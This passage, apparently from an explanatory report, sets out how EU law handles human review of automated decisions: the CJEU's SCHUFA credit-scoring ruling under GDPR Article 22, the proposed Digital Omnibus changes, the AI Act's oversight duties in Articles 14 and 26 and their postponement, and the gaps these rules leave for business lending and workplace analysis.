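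In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and applied Article 22 to the analysis itself. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

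SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it had done the analysis and somebody else had made the decision. The court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who formally had the final say. It reasoned that doing otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would escape the rule and the lender often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The court did not settle how much weight on a score is too much. If a bank's analysts follow a score in 95 per cent of cases, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be good. To show that its analysts make the decisions, the bank would need evidence that they look at other information and sometimes reach a different conclusion because of it. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another. The same reasoning could apply to a bank's own software, but the court did not have to decide that.

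The European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and still has to negotiate the final text, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article therefore remains in force.

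### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Two of the Act's articles deal with human oversight, one aimed mainly at the companies that make these systems and the other at the organisations that use them.

Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the first rule, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

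- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must also tell those people that it is being used.

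A signature from somebody who cannot interpret or change the output would not satisfy these articles. The articles require the conditions for a real review, but not proof that one took place. They do not require a person to approve every result, except that two people must separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. They set no minimum time per case and no limit on how many errors a reviewer may miss. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, because trained reviewers often accept wrong results.

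| | What it requires for the human reviewer | Is a formal sign-off enough? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | To take a decision outside the rule, a reviewer who considers the case and can change the result | No | In force |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | A system that she can understand, override and stop | No, but she need not approve each result | Not yet applicable |
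| **AI Act, Article 26** | Competence, training, authority and support from her employer | No, if she lacks any of these | Not yet applicable |

The two AI Act articles were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also weakened a general duty to train staff, so that employers must take measures to support staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

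Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply will fall under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduces lending software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without following Articles 14 and 26. The GDPR would still apply to the bank's decisions about individuals.

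Neither law fully deals with the recruiting director's problem. He had the authority to reject a recommendation, and a European employer could cite that authority under Article 26 even while colleagues made him defend every rejection. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further. It protects staff from dismissal or discipline for overseeing the automated decisions that online platforms make about couriers, drivers and other people who work through them.

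Much of the analysis that people delegate at work falls outside these rules. Article 22 protects individuals, and the AI Act's lending category covers only the creditworthiness of individuals. If the furniture wholesaler that wants a €400,000 credit line is a company, the bank could let software set the limit without breaking either rule. Nor do the rules cover a purchasing manager's comparison of two companies' deliveries. In both cases, the employer decides whether the person who signs has the time to read the file, the power to change the figure, and the freedom to do so without having to defend herself.
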